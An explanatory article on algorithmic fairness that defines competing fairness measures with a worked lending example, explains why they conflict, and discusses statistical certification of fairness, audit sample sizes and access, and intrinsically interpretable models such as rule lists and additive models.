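# Interpretable Models and Post-Hoc Explanations as Evidence That a Model Is Fair

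## Background: decision models, protected features and measures of fairness

Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations are two ways to make a machine-learning system's decisions understandable to people. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or extra medical care, and many countries forbid these institutions to treat people worse because of sex, race or religion. Whether an understandable account of a model can serve as evidence that the model is fair depends partly on what "fair" means, and researchers have defined it in several conflicting ways.

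The models at issue are classifiers, which are functions that take a person's features and return a decision. A lender's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode, and return "approve" or "deny". Usually, a learning algorithm fits this function to records of past loans, so that its decisions match as closely as possible which borrowers repaid. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and approve everyone above a threshold.

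People can understand a classifier in two ways. A developer can build an intrinsically interpretable model, such as a short rule list, whose form lets a person follow how it decides. Or the developer can train whatever model predicts best, often one with far too many parameters to read, and then apply a separate method that produces an account of its decisions, called a post-hoc explanation. One common kind lists how much each feature contributed to a denial.

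### Protected features and proxies

A protected feature is one that, for legal or ethical reasons, a decision should not depend on, such as sex or race. Different statutes protect different features. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists sex, race, colour, national origin, age, religion and marital status among those protected by US credit law. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (Baumann and Rumberger, 2018) summarises the German equal-treatment act of 2006, which also covers disability and sexual orientation but leaves out marital status.

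Deleting a protected feature from the data can leave information about it in other features. An unprotected feature that carries such information is called a proxy. The usual example is zip code, which is a good guide to race where housing is segregated. For that reason Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, leave zip code off their list of legitimate financial features, along with the applicant's educational institution and some occupations. Other proxies can be harder to spot. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) gives study time and prior health care as examples of sensible predictors that can still depend on protected features. A lender that removed every feature with some link to race or sex might have few useful predictors left.

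### Four measures of fairness

The following table describes an invented lender with 200 applicants, 100 in each of two protected groups. It includes whether each applicant would repay if approved, which no real lender knows.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 60 | 30 |
| Would default | 20 | 60 |
| Would default, and approved | 5 | 15 |
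| All approved | 65 | 45 |

In the formulas below, A is the applicant's group, Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default, and D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. P(D = 1 | A = 1) is the share of Group 1 that the lender approves.

**Demographic parity** holds when the share of people approved is the same in each protected group:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 2)

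The lender approves 65% of Group 1 and 45% of Group 2, a gap of 20 percentage points, so parity fails. Some rules use the ratio instead of the difference. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites US guidelines on employee selection, under which no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest. Here the ratio is 45/65, or about 0.69, which would be below the four-fifths threshold.

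*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two well-known weaknesses of parity. Parity permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If the lender picked 40 reliable payers from Group 1 and 40 people at random from Group 2, parity would hold, but on average 24 of the 40 from Group 2 would default. Parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever repayment rates differ between the groups. In this example, approving exactly those who will repay means approving 80 people in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2.

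**Equalised odds**, the measure that Hardt and colleagues propose instead, holds when, among people with the same true outcome, the share approved is the same in each protected group:

P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 60 of 80 in Group 1 and 30 of 40 in Group 2, or 75% of each. Among those who would default, it approves 5 of 20 in Group 1 and 15 of 60 in Group 2, or 25% of each. The decisions in this table therefore satisfy equalised odds but not parity. A weaker measure, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay.

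Calculating equalised odds requires knowing whether denied applicants would have repaid, but a lender observes repayment only for the loans it makes. Popoola and Sheppard note this as a limitation of all credit data. The invented lender's records would include 65 approvals in one group and 45 in the other, with 60 and 30 of those loans repaid, but not whether the other 90 applicants would have repaid. The lender could compute demographic parity but would have to estimate equalised odds.

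**Fairness through unawareness** holds when no decision changes if only protected features are changed. Writing f for the classifier and x for the unprotected features, the condition is:

f(x, a) = f(x, a′), for every x and every pair of groups a and a′

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness through unawareness as not using protected features explicitly, so a classifier that never receives the protected feature satisfies it automatically. The measure's weakness is that other features can act as proxies for the protected one. In the paper's example, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour alone satisfies unawareness but overcharges members of that race.

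**Counterfactual fairness** is the answer that Kusner and colleagues give to this problem. It asks what decision the same person would have received as a member of another group, allowing for everything that group membership would have altered. Let D(a′) be the decision that the person would have received had the protected feature been a′. The condition is:

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a), for every x, a and a′

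Evaluating the right-hand side requires a causal model, meaning a set of equations for which features influence which others. The analyst infers the person's hidden traits, such as aggressiveness, from the observed features, sets the protected feature to its new value, and then recomputes everything downstream of it, including car colour and the decision. Pricing by colour fails this measure because a change of race changes the likely colour and hence the price. Kusner and colleagues also show that, if the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both colour and race passes, since it can use race to correct for the innocent preference for red cars. That insurer violates unawareness, so satisfying one of these two measures can mean violating the other.

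The causal model is a strong assumption, and two analysts can disagree about it without any data to settle the matter. Switching only the protected feature avoids the need for a causal model, but Popoola and Sheppard point out that this can describe a kind of person who rarely exists, such as a Black applicant with the address and history typical of a white one. They instead compare each applicant with a real one from the other group who has similar finances and the same repayment outcome, though they do not claim that the match is a true counterfactual. Counterfactual fairness may also differ little from demographic parity, as *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* argues. It implies demographic parity if nothing in the causal model influences group membership. The hidden traits then have the same distribution in both groups, so a classifier that gives every individual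 the same decision when their group is switched in the causal model must approve both groups at the same rate.

### Why the measures conflict

Lenders and courts often also care whether a score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group, and that denied applicants would also have repaid at the same rate in each group. The condition on approved applicants is called predictive parity. The invented lender fails it, because 60 of 65 approved applicants repay in Group 1 (92%), compared with 30 of 45 in Group 2 (67%). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that calibration matters because if the same score means different things in different groups, whoever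 acts on it has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

A different classifier might do better, so others are worth trying on the same 200 people. Each cell for a group gives approved repayers plus approved defaulters.

| Approval policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier above | 60 + 5 | 30 + 15 | No (65%, 45%) | Yes | No (92%, 67%) |
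| Perfect foresight | 80 + 0 | 40 + 0 | No (80%, 40%) | Yes | Yes |
| 40 sure repayers per group | 40 + 0 | 40 + 0 | Yes | No (50%, 100% of repayers) | Yes |
| A lottery for half the applicants | 40 + 10 | 20 + 30 | Yes | Yes | No (80%, 40%) |

Any two of the three measures can hold together, though with drawbacks, but all three cannot. Suppose that equalised odds holds, so that the lender approves the same share t of repayers and the same share f of defaulters in both groups. The approval rates are then 0.8t + 0.2f in Group 1 and 0.4t + 0.6f in Group 2. Demographic parity requires these rates to be equal, which gives 0.4t = 0.4f, so t = f. The lender therefore approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, and approved applicants repay at their group's overall rate, 80% in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2. Predictive parity and calibration both fail. The argument works for any two unequal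 repayment rates, provided the lender approves someone.

Giving up demographic parity does not remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that ties the remaining quantities together. In the lending notation, with p for a group's repayment rate and v for the share of approved applicants who repay, it reads:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

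For Group 1 this gives 4 × 1/12 × 3/4 = 1/4, and for Group 2 it gives 2/3 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/4, as in the table. If v is instead equal across the groups, the ratio of f to t must be six times as large in Group 1 as in Group 2, because p/(1 − p) is six times as large. Equalised odds therefore fails unless the lender never approves a defaulter.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a tool that satisfied predictive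 parity had to show some imbalance of the kind ProPublica reported, so the two sides were largely arguing about which measure to use.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a parallel result for scores. Scores can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups' underlying rates are equal. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people with the good outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people with the bad outcome. Even meeting all three approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including by human judgement. Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, treats the conflict between demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration as an established constraint on the field. A claim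 that a classifier is fair is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a measure.

Kusner and colleagues think the conflict matters less than this suggests. If members of Group 2 default more often because prejudiced employers turned them away, then group membership caused the difference in repayment. They hold that a fair decision should rest on predictors that group membership does not cause. This turns a statistical dispute into a causal and moral one about which differences between groups a lender may act on.

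### Fair outcomes and fair process

Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration all concern outcomes, meaning who gets what and how often the decisions are right. How the classifier reaches its decisions is a separate question. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues take this distinction from research on organisations, where distributive fairness concerns the results of a decision and procedural fairness concerns how it is reached. They link unfair process to direct discrimination and unfair outcomes to indirect discrimination.

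Two lenders can produce the same outcomes through different processes. Suppose the invented lender approves everyone with a credit score above 650, and that this produces the first table. A rival applies the same rule to Group 1 but approves members of Group 2 only if they have spent more than five years in their job, which also happens to select 30 repayers and 15 defaulters. The two lenders have identical tables, so they score the same on every outcome measure. But the rival would deny a Group 2 applicant with a credit score of 700 and two years in the job, and approve an otherwise identical applicant from Group 1. Its classifier therefore violates fairness through unawareness, which is a condition on process.

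Hardt and colleagues prove a general form of this limit. Tests that use only decisions, true outcomes and group membership cannot distinguish some situations in which the features depend on one another differently, even when people would judge one fair and the other unfair. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "hidden procedural bias" for cases where decisions match but the reasoning behind them differs, and report substantial amounts of it in models trained for fair outcomes on credit, income and mortgage data. They detect it by comparing feature attributions, a type of post-hoc explanation, so their evidence is only as reliable as the attribution method.

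Wang and colleagues use similar tools on one synthetic and six real datasets and find that bias in the data and bias in the process can cancel out. When the training data favoured one group, optimising for demographic parity produced models whose process favoured the other group, which evened out the outcomes. When the data were unbiased and the process was fair, the outcomes were also fair.

US law on credit now depends on much the same distinction. A claim of disparate treatment concerns process, such as when a lender applies different standards to men and women. A claim of disparate impact concerns outcomes. It applies when a neutral policy falls more heavily on one group, unless the policy serves a business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity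 Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, as summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination, including using neutral policies as a pretext for it, HousingWire reports. Two civic organisations sued over the rule in October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

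*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports that Xiang and Raji object to the way computer scientists use the word "procedural". They hold that procedural justice in law covers the whole system around a decision, including the rules that bind the decision-maker, and that an algorithm's inner workings are a small part of it. For example, a lender could use a classifier with a faultless internal process but give applicants no chance to correct a mistaken record.

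### Access to the model

An outsider's access to a model determines what they can check. Black-box access lets them only submit inputs and see outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect the model's parameters and internal computation. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and other information about how a developer built and uses the system.

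An auditor with black-box access and a suitable sample of applicants can compute demographic parity from the outputs, and equalised odds if the sample includes true outcomes. The auditor can also look for breaches of unawareness by submitting the same file twice with only the protected feature changed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because the outputs show how the system itself behaves. But testing every possible file is difficult. A classifier with 20 yes-or-no features besides the protected one has 1,048,576 possible files for each group, and real systems have far more. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases alone. White-box access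 lets an auditor examine the computation directly, but the auditor still needs true outcomes to assess equalised odds and a causal model to assess counterfactual fairness.

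## What it means to certify that a model is fair

A fairness certificate is a claim that a specific model has a specific fairness property, with evidence that a sceptical outsider can check. For example, a lender might issue this certificate: "Among people who applied for a loan in 2026, version 3 of our classifier approves Groups 1 and 2 at rates that differ by at most 5 percentage points. We tested this on a random sample of their files, using a method that wrongly issues a certificate at most 5% of the time. Any auditor may rerun the test."

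This certificate has six parts: a property (demographic parity), a model (version 3), a population (the 2026 applicants), a tolerance (5 points), a confidence level (95%) and the evidence. If any part is missing, an outsider cannot tell what the lender is claiming or whether the claim is true.

### Model, population, tolerance and confidence

A certificate has to identify the exact model, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. A lender that runs its own classifier can keep a copy of every version, but a company that rents a language model can't, and the provider may change or withdraw the model at any time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models how much to invest in a startup, changing only the founder's name and university in the pitch. Of four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer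 available through the same service. The fourth had the same name and received the same prompts, but its pattern of results across nine comparisons had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although the evidence on any single comparison was weaker. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so an employer could hold a valid audit of a model that has since been withdrawn. Facchini recommends repeating audits whenever the model changes and recording the model version with every response.

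Whether a classifier satisfies demographic parity depends on the population it is used on. The invented lender approves 75% of people who would repay and 25% of those who would default. Suppose it opened a branch where 80 of every 100 Group 2 applicants would repay, instead of 40, and these approval rates stayed the same. The same classifier would then approve 65% of each group at that branch and satisfy parity. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) checks a hiring classifier for parity under a "population model", which is an assumed probability distribution over candidates' features. If that distribution is wrong, the result may not hold for real candidates.

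A tolerance is necessary because two approval rates are almost never exactly equal. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, argue for setting the tolerance in advance, based on the legal, ethical or practical context. A lender that chose its tolerance after seeing the results could always set it just above the gap. The four-fifths rule is a tolerance on the ratio of two rates instead of their difference.

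The confidence level accounts for chance variation in sampling. If the lender's 100 applicants per group are a random sample of a larger population, the observed 20-point gap is an estimate of the true gap. By the usual normal approximation, a 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from 6.5 to 33.5 points. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites work by Barrainkua and colleagues showing that ordinary sampling fluctuation can reverse the conclusion of a fairness audit.

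### Test results, assurances and legal findings

People often offer other statements in place of a certificate. A test result, such as "65% and 45% in last month's files", describes only the people in one sample. A company's assurance that its model is fair may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. An explanation of how a model decides might supply evidence for a certificate, but it is not itself a claim that any fairness property holds.

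Legal compliance depends on more than the model. A large gap in approval rates can be lawful, and a lender with equal rates may still have discriminated intentionally. Facchini's models invested more in founders from elite universities in all 16 test runs, but Facchini does not call this unfair, because education is not a protected feature and the extra investment might be economically justified.

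Failing to detect a gap between groups is weaker than certifying that there is none, though some statisticians treat the two as equivalent. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval for the gap includes zero. Suppose a lender supplied only 20 files per group, with 13 approvals in one and 9 in the other. The approval rates are 65% and 45%, but the interval for the gap runs from about −10 to 50 points. Because that interval includes zero, a lender with a 20-point gap would earn a certificate by supplying less evidence.

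A sounder rule is to compare the whole interval with the tolerance. The auditor can certify the model if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance, or certify a violation if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the auditor needs more data. With a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor could certify a violation from the 100 files per group, but would need more data if there were only the 20 files per group.

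### Every input or an average over a population

Some fairness measures make a claim about every possible input, while others concern averages over a population. The two need different evidence.

| Measure | What the claim covers | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Every possible file | A proof covering all files, or evidence that the model never receives the protected feature |
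| Counterfactual fairness | Every possible person, under a causal model | A proof covering all of them, and agreement on the causal model |
| Demographic parity | Average over applicants | A random sample of decisions |
| Equalised odds | Averages over those who would repay and those who would default | A random sample of decisions with true outcomes |
| Predictive parity | Average over approved applicants | A random sample of approvals with true outcomes |

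A single counterexample disproves a claim about every input, but testing can prove the claim only if the auditor tests every input. Formal verification instead proves that no counterexample exists within a specified domain, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). The survey adds that verifying group measures such as demographic parity means reasoning about probabilities, because these measures are defined relative to a population. One unfair decision does not disprove the claim that a model satisfies such a measure, and a few thousand random cases can be strong evidence for it.

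### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the lender's approval gap to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The auditor draws n files at random from each group and submits them to the classifier. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share approved in the sample, p̂, is likely to be from the true share, p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The inequality holds for any classifier, any true approval rate and any sample size, provided that the files are independent random draws.

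If both estimated rates are within 2.5 points of the truth, the estimated gap is within 5 points. The auditor can allow each estimate a 2.5% chance of missing by more than that, so the chance that either does is at most 5%. Setting t = 0.025 and the right-hand side to 0.025 gives

n = ln(80) / (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 3,506

files per group, or 7,012 in total. This number is sufficient but not necessary. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the two rates reduces it to 1,476 per group, and the normal approximation reduces it to about 769. The required sample also grows quickly with precision. By the first method, estimating the gap to within 1 point takes 87,641 files per group.

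Estimating a gap to within 5 points does not certify that the gap is below 5 points, because an observed gap of 3 points could mean a true gap as large as 8. To certify a 5-point tolerance from an observed gap of 3, the auditor must estimate the gap to within 2 points, which takes 21,911 files per group.

Equalised odds requires even more data, because it compares four approval rates instead of two. Keeping the same overall confidence and the same 5-point margin on each gap takes 4,061 files for each combination of group and outcome. Only 20% of Group 1 would default, so the auditor would need about 20,300 Group 1 applicants to find enough defaulters, and would have to know which of them would have defaulted. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors share the work of a large audit. Each queries a language model separately and sends the others only summary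 statistics, which are enough to estimate demographic parity over all their queries.

### Rare behaviour

An audit of this size can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose the classifier denies anyone whose degree comes from one particular country, and that 1 applicant in 10,000 in each group has such a degree. The chance that none of the 7,012 files includes one is

0.9999^7012 ≈ 0.496

so the auditor misses the behaviour about half the time. A 95% chance of drawing at least one such file would take 29,956 files, and the auditor would still have to notice that one denial was unusual. The parity certificate would remain true throughout, because the rule changes each group's approval rate by at most 0.01 points. Among a million applicants, however, about 100 would be subject to a rule that may amount to discrimination by national origin.

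Similar arithmetic applies to unawareness. If the auditor submits each of the 7,012 files twice, changing only the protected feature, and no decision changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that changing that feature would alter the decision for fewer than about 1 in 2,340 applicants. That is a useful certificate about a population, but it does not establish unawareness, which allows no exceptions.

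### Recent statistical methods

The calculation above compares two groups chosen in advance. Auditors often want to compare many, such as young women of each race, and some of these groups will show large gaps by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for certifying many groups at once. It requires only the model's predictions and the true outcomes on data held out from training. The auditor resamples these data many times, each time recording the largest error in any group's estimated gap after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these errors sets margins that hold for all the groups together with about 95% confidence. This guarantee is exact only for large samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for samples of any size. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 cases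 and about 90% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès treat a false certificate as more harmful than a false accusation, so when they certify groups, they limit the chance that even one certificate is false. They use a looser standard for flagging groups with large gaps, limiting only the expected share of flags that are false.

They applied both procedures to COMPAS. Instead of making a general claim of predictive parity, as Northpointe had, they calculated with 90% confidence that among defendants labelled high-risk, the reoffending rate was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. By this measure, a high-risk label was no less accurate for black defendants than for white defendants. But when they looked for groups whose members were wrongly labelled high-risk at a rate at least 5 percentage points above average, they flagged nearly every group of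 people under 25.

An auditor of a model in use may want to check results as they arrive and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary statistical tests do not allow this, because repeated checking increases the chance of a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. In a simplified version, the gambler starts with £1 and bets half of the current sum on each pair of loan applicants, one from each group. If the lender approves only the Group 1 applicant, the sum grows by half. If it approves only the Group 2 applicant, the sum halves. If both get the same decision, the sum stays the same. When the approval rates are equal, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching £20 is therefore evidence of a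 gap at the 5% level, whenever it happens. With approval rates of 65% and 45%, the gambler would need roughly 85 pairs to reach £20.

The full method adjusts the stake based on earlier results and can include a tolerance. It kept its guaranteed false-alarm rate in an experiment where Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. The method is designed to detect unfairness, so failing to win money from the bets does not show that the model is fair. To certify a model this way, the auditor would have to bet against the claim that the gap exceeds the tolerance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends related methods to auditors who choose each new test based on earlier results.

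Other researchers reduce the number of queries by making assumptions about the model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, use Hoeffding's inequality to prove that if the classifier belongs to a known finite family, some fixed list of test cases gives an accurate estimate of the parity gap for every member. The list's length grows only with the logarithm of the family's size.

Large language models are too complex for that approach, so Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, approximate them with smaller models. At each step, they train two small models to match the answers received so far, one with the largest possible fairness gap and one with the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. They then query the audited model on the inputs where the small models disagree most. They measured the gap in how reliably a model ranks true cases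 above false ones, such as toxic comments above harmless ones. On a comment classifier they had deliberately biased, they needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified random sampling. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, which they used to infer occupations from short biographies, they needed 340 compared with 1,748.

These savings make the result less certain. If the small models match the audited one poorly, the true gap may lie outside the calculated range, which happened more often with GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues say the range should not be treated as a guarantee in such cases. They also warn that their bounds certify, at best, one measure on one set of inputs at one moment.

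### How much access an audit needs

The audits described so far need only black-box access. Whether auditors should get more is disputed, because companies want to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much extra access helps. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of parity gaps, then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate the gap of an unseen classifier. They varied three resources: the number of queries (4 to 100), the size of the auditing network (500 to 200,000 parameters), and whether the network received only the classifier's decisions or also its raw scores and internal layers.

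For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger auditing networks reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. More access probably helped so little because a parity gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the necessary information. Access mattered much more in a separate test of whether a developer had secretly returned the answer to a different input, where auditors who saw only the decisions did no better than chance.

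These findings do not contradict Casper and colleagues, who were concerned with hidden bias and manipulated outputs. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules on auditing should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Their classifiers had only five input features, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems. Because they studied only average gaps, an auditor trying to show that a property holds for every input would still have a strong reason to ask for white-box access.

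### What an audit leaves for explanations

An audit can measure a gap without revealing its cause. The lender that uses one credit-score threshold for everyone and the rival that applies a different rule to Group 2 have the same approval rates, but they need different remedies. A faithful explanation could distinguish the two. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports experiments in which an auditing tool compared explanations across groups. The tool identified the features behind unequal treatment that demographic parity had failed to detect.

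Explanations can also suggest which inputs to test. If an explanation indicates that the classifier gives weight to the country of an applicant's degree, an auditor can submit files that differ only in that country. A few such queries may reveal a problem that a test of 7,012 random files would miss half the time. Even an unreliable explanation can be useful here, because the auditor checks the suspicion against the classifier's answers. But an explanation that raises no suspicion is not evidence that the untested inputs are safe.

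Finally, explanations can help show whether a gap has a legitimate ground. Suppose that 80 of the lender's Group 1 applicants and 40 of its Group 2 applicants have a stable income, and that in both groups the lender approves 75% of these people and 25% of the rest. It approves 65% of Group 1 and 45% of Group 2 overall, but there is no gap between people with the same income status. Chugg and colleagues call this comparison conditional statistical parity and include it among the measures their method can test. An auditor must decide which factors to hold constant before calculating it, and an explanation can show which factors the classifier uses. People must still judge whether stable income is a legitimate factor.

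## Models built to be interpretable

Anyone with a copy of an intrinsically interpretable model can see which features matter and work out a decision by hand. Developers can choose among several kinds, which differ in how much of the computation a person can follow.

### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that apply in order. The first rule that fits a person determines the decision, and a default covers everyone else. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. A learning algorithm produced it from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida.

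| Step | Who it applies to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| 2 | People aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| 3 | People with more than three prior offences | Arrest |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

Step 1 does not apply to a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, but step 2 does, so the prediction is arrest and the later steps are irrelevant. If she were 24 with the same record, she would reach step 4 and the prediction would be no arrest.

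The list explicitly uses age and sex. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, so it violates fairness through unawareness. Rudin describes sex as an optional input.

The algorithm, called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases, or 50 cases in 5,000. CORELS can prove that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower total, and it did so for the Broward County data in under a minute. "Certifiably optimal" refers to this total, which does not measure fairness.

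A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer determines the next. The standard algorithm, CART (1984), chooses one question at a time, without checking whether a different early question would lead to a better tree. Rudin warns that such methods can produce 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Newer algorithms search for the best tree overall, but Schwartz, Berton and van Erven note in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) that this is practical only when there are not too many features.

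Following one person through a decision tree is much easier than understanding the whole tree, which can have 256 end points if it asks each person up to eight questions. People can also misread a tree's structure. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite a finding by Bell and colleagues that people asked for the most important feature tend to pick the one in the first question, which is not always the right answer.

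### Point scores and additive models

A scoring system gives points for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. A lender might give 2 points for a stable income and 1 for more than five years in a job, subtract 1 for a recent missed payment, and approve anyone with at least 2 points. An applicant with a stable income, a new job and a missed payment would score 1 and be denied.

People designed scoring systems by hand long before machine learning. Rudin mentions a 1928 model of parole violation that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Modern algorithms choose the points from data. One of them, RiskSLIM, considers whole numbers from −10 to 10 for each feature and penalises a system for each feature it uses. With 20 features there are 21^20 possible systems, or about 3 × 10^26, so the search is difficult. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary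 statistical model is easier, but Rudin says the results tend to be less accurate.

A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and f₁ might describe how the score changes with income. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model usually converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A developer can plot each function to see exactly what the model adds up. Many versions also include functions of two features, such as income and age together. In neural additive models, a small neural network learns each function.

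Koike (2026), in *BAM*, works through an example of predicting whether a Titanic passenger survived. The model adds three functions, each of two features, to a constant of −0.010. For one passenger, who died, the functions contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. With the constant, the total is about −1.92, which gives a survival probability of about 13%. Almost all of the total comes from the second function, so a reader knows to examine that function's plot.

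Koike argues that additive models often learn curves and surfaces too irregular for an expert to check against existing knowledge. BAM therefore restricts each two-feature function to a single smooth hill or valley. On six datasets, a version with 15 of these functions was about as accurate as standard additive models, and on some it was nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted two-feature functions.

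### Concept bottleneck models

Rules and curves are useful only if the features mean something to a person, and a single pixel in a photograph does not. A concept bottleneck model addresses this problem in two stages. When the model identifies a bird, for example, the first stage estimates concepts such as wing colour from the photograph, and the second stage chooses a species from those concepts alone.

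The first stage is usually an opaque neural network. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the second stage, which is supposed to be interpretable, is often a neural network too. A reader would then know the concepts but not how the model combines them.

The concepts can also carry information that their names do not suggest, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose the first stage of a lender's model reads bank records and rates "stable income" from 0 to 1. It might learn to give 0.90 to reliable earners in Group 1 and 0.91 to equally reliable earners in Group 2. A person would read both ratings as stable income, but the second stage could use the difference to tell the groups apart.

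One remedy is to round each rating to yes or no. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 possible combinations, which limits how much extra information they can carry. Some leakage is still possible, because the first stage could output "yes" more often for borderline cases in one group. One way to check for this is to compare its outputs with human judgements separately for each group.

Schwartz and colleagues combined yes-or-no concepts with a decision tree up to eight questions deep. On a set of bird photographs, this matched the accuracy of a model that used unrounded concepts and a second-stage network with 60,000 parameters. But the tree handled only 57% of the photographs. The rest went to an opaque model that used the image directly instead of the concepts.

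### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin reasons that if an explanation agreed with a model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A separate explanation of a model that is too complicated to understand must therefore be wrong about some inputs. An explanation that matches 90% of a model's decisions would be wrong about 1,000 of every 10,000 applicants, and all 1,000 could belong to the same group.

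An explanation can also predict a model's decisions correctly while misdescribing how the model makes them. Rudin believes ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the commercial risk score. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. COMPAS may instead have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

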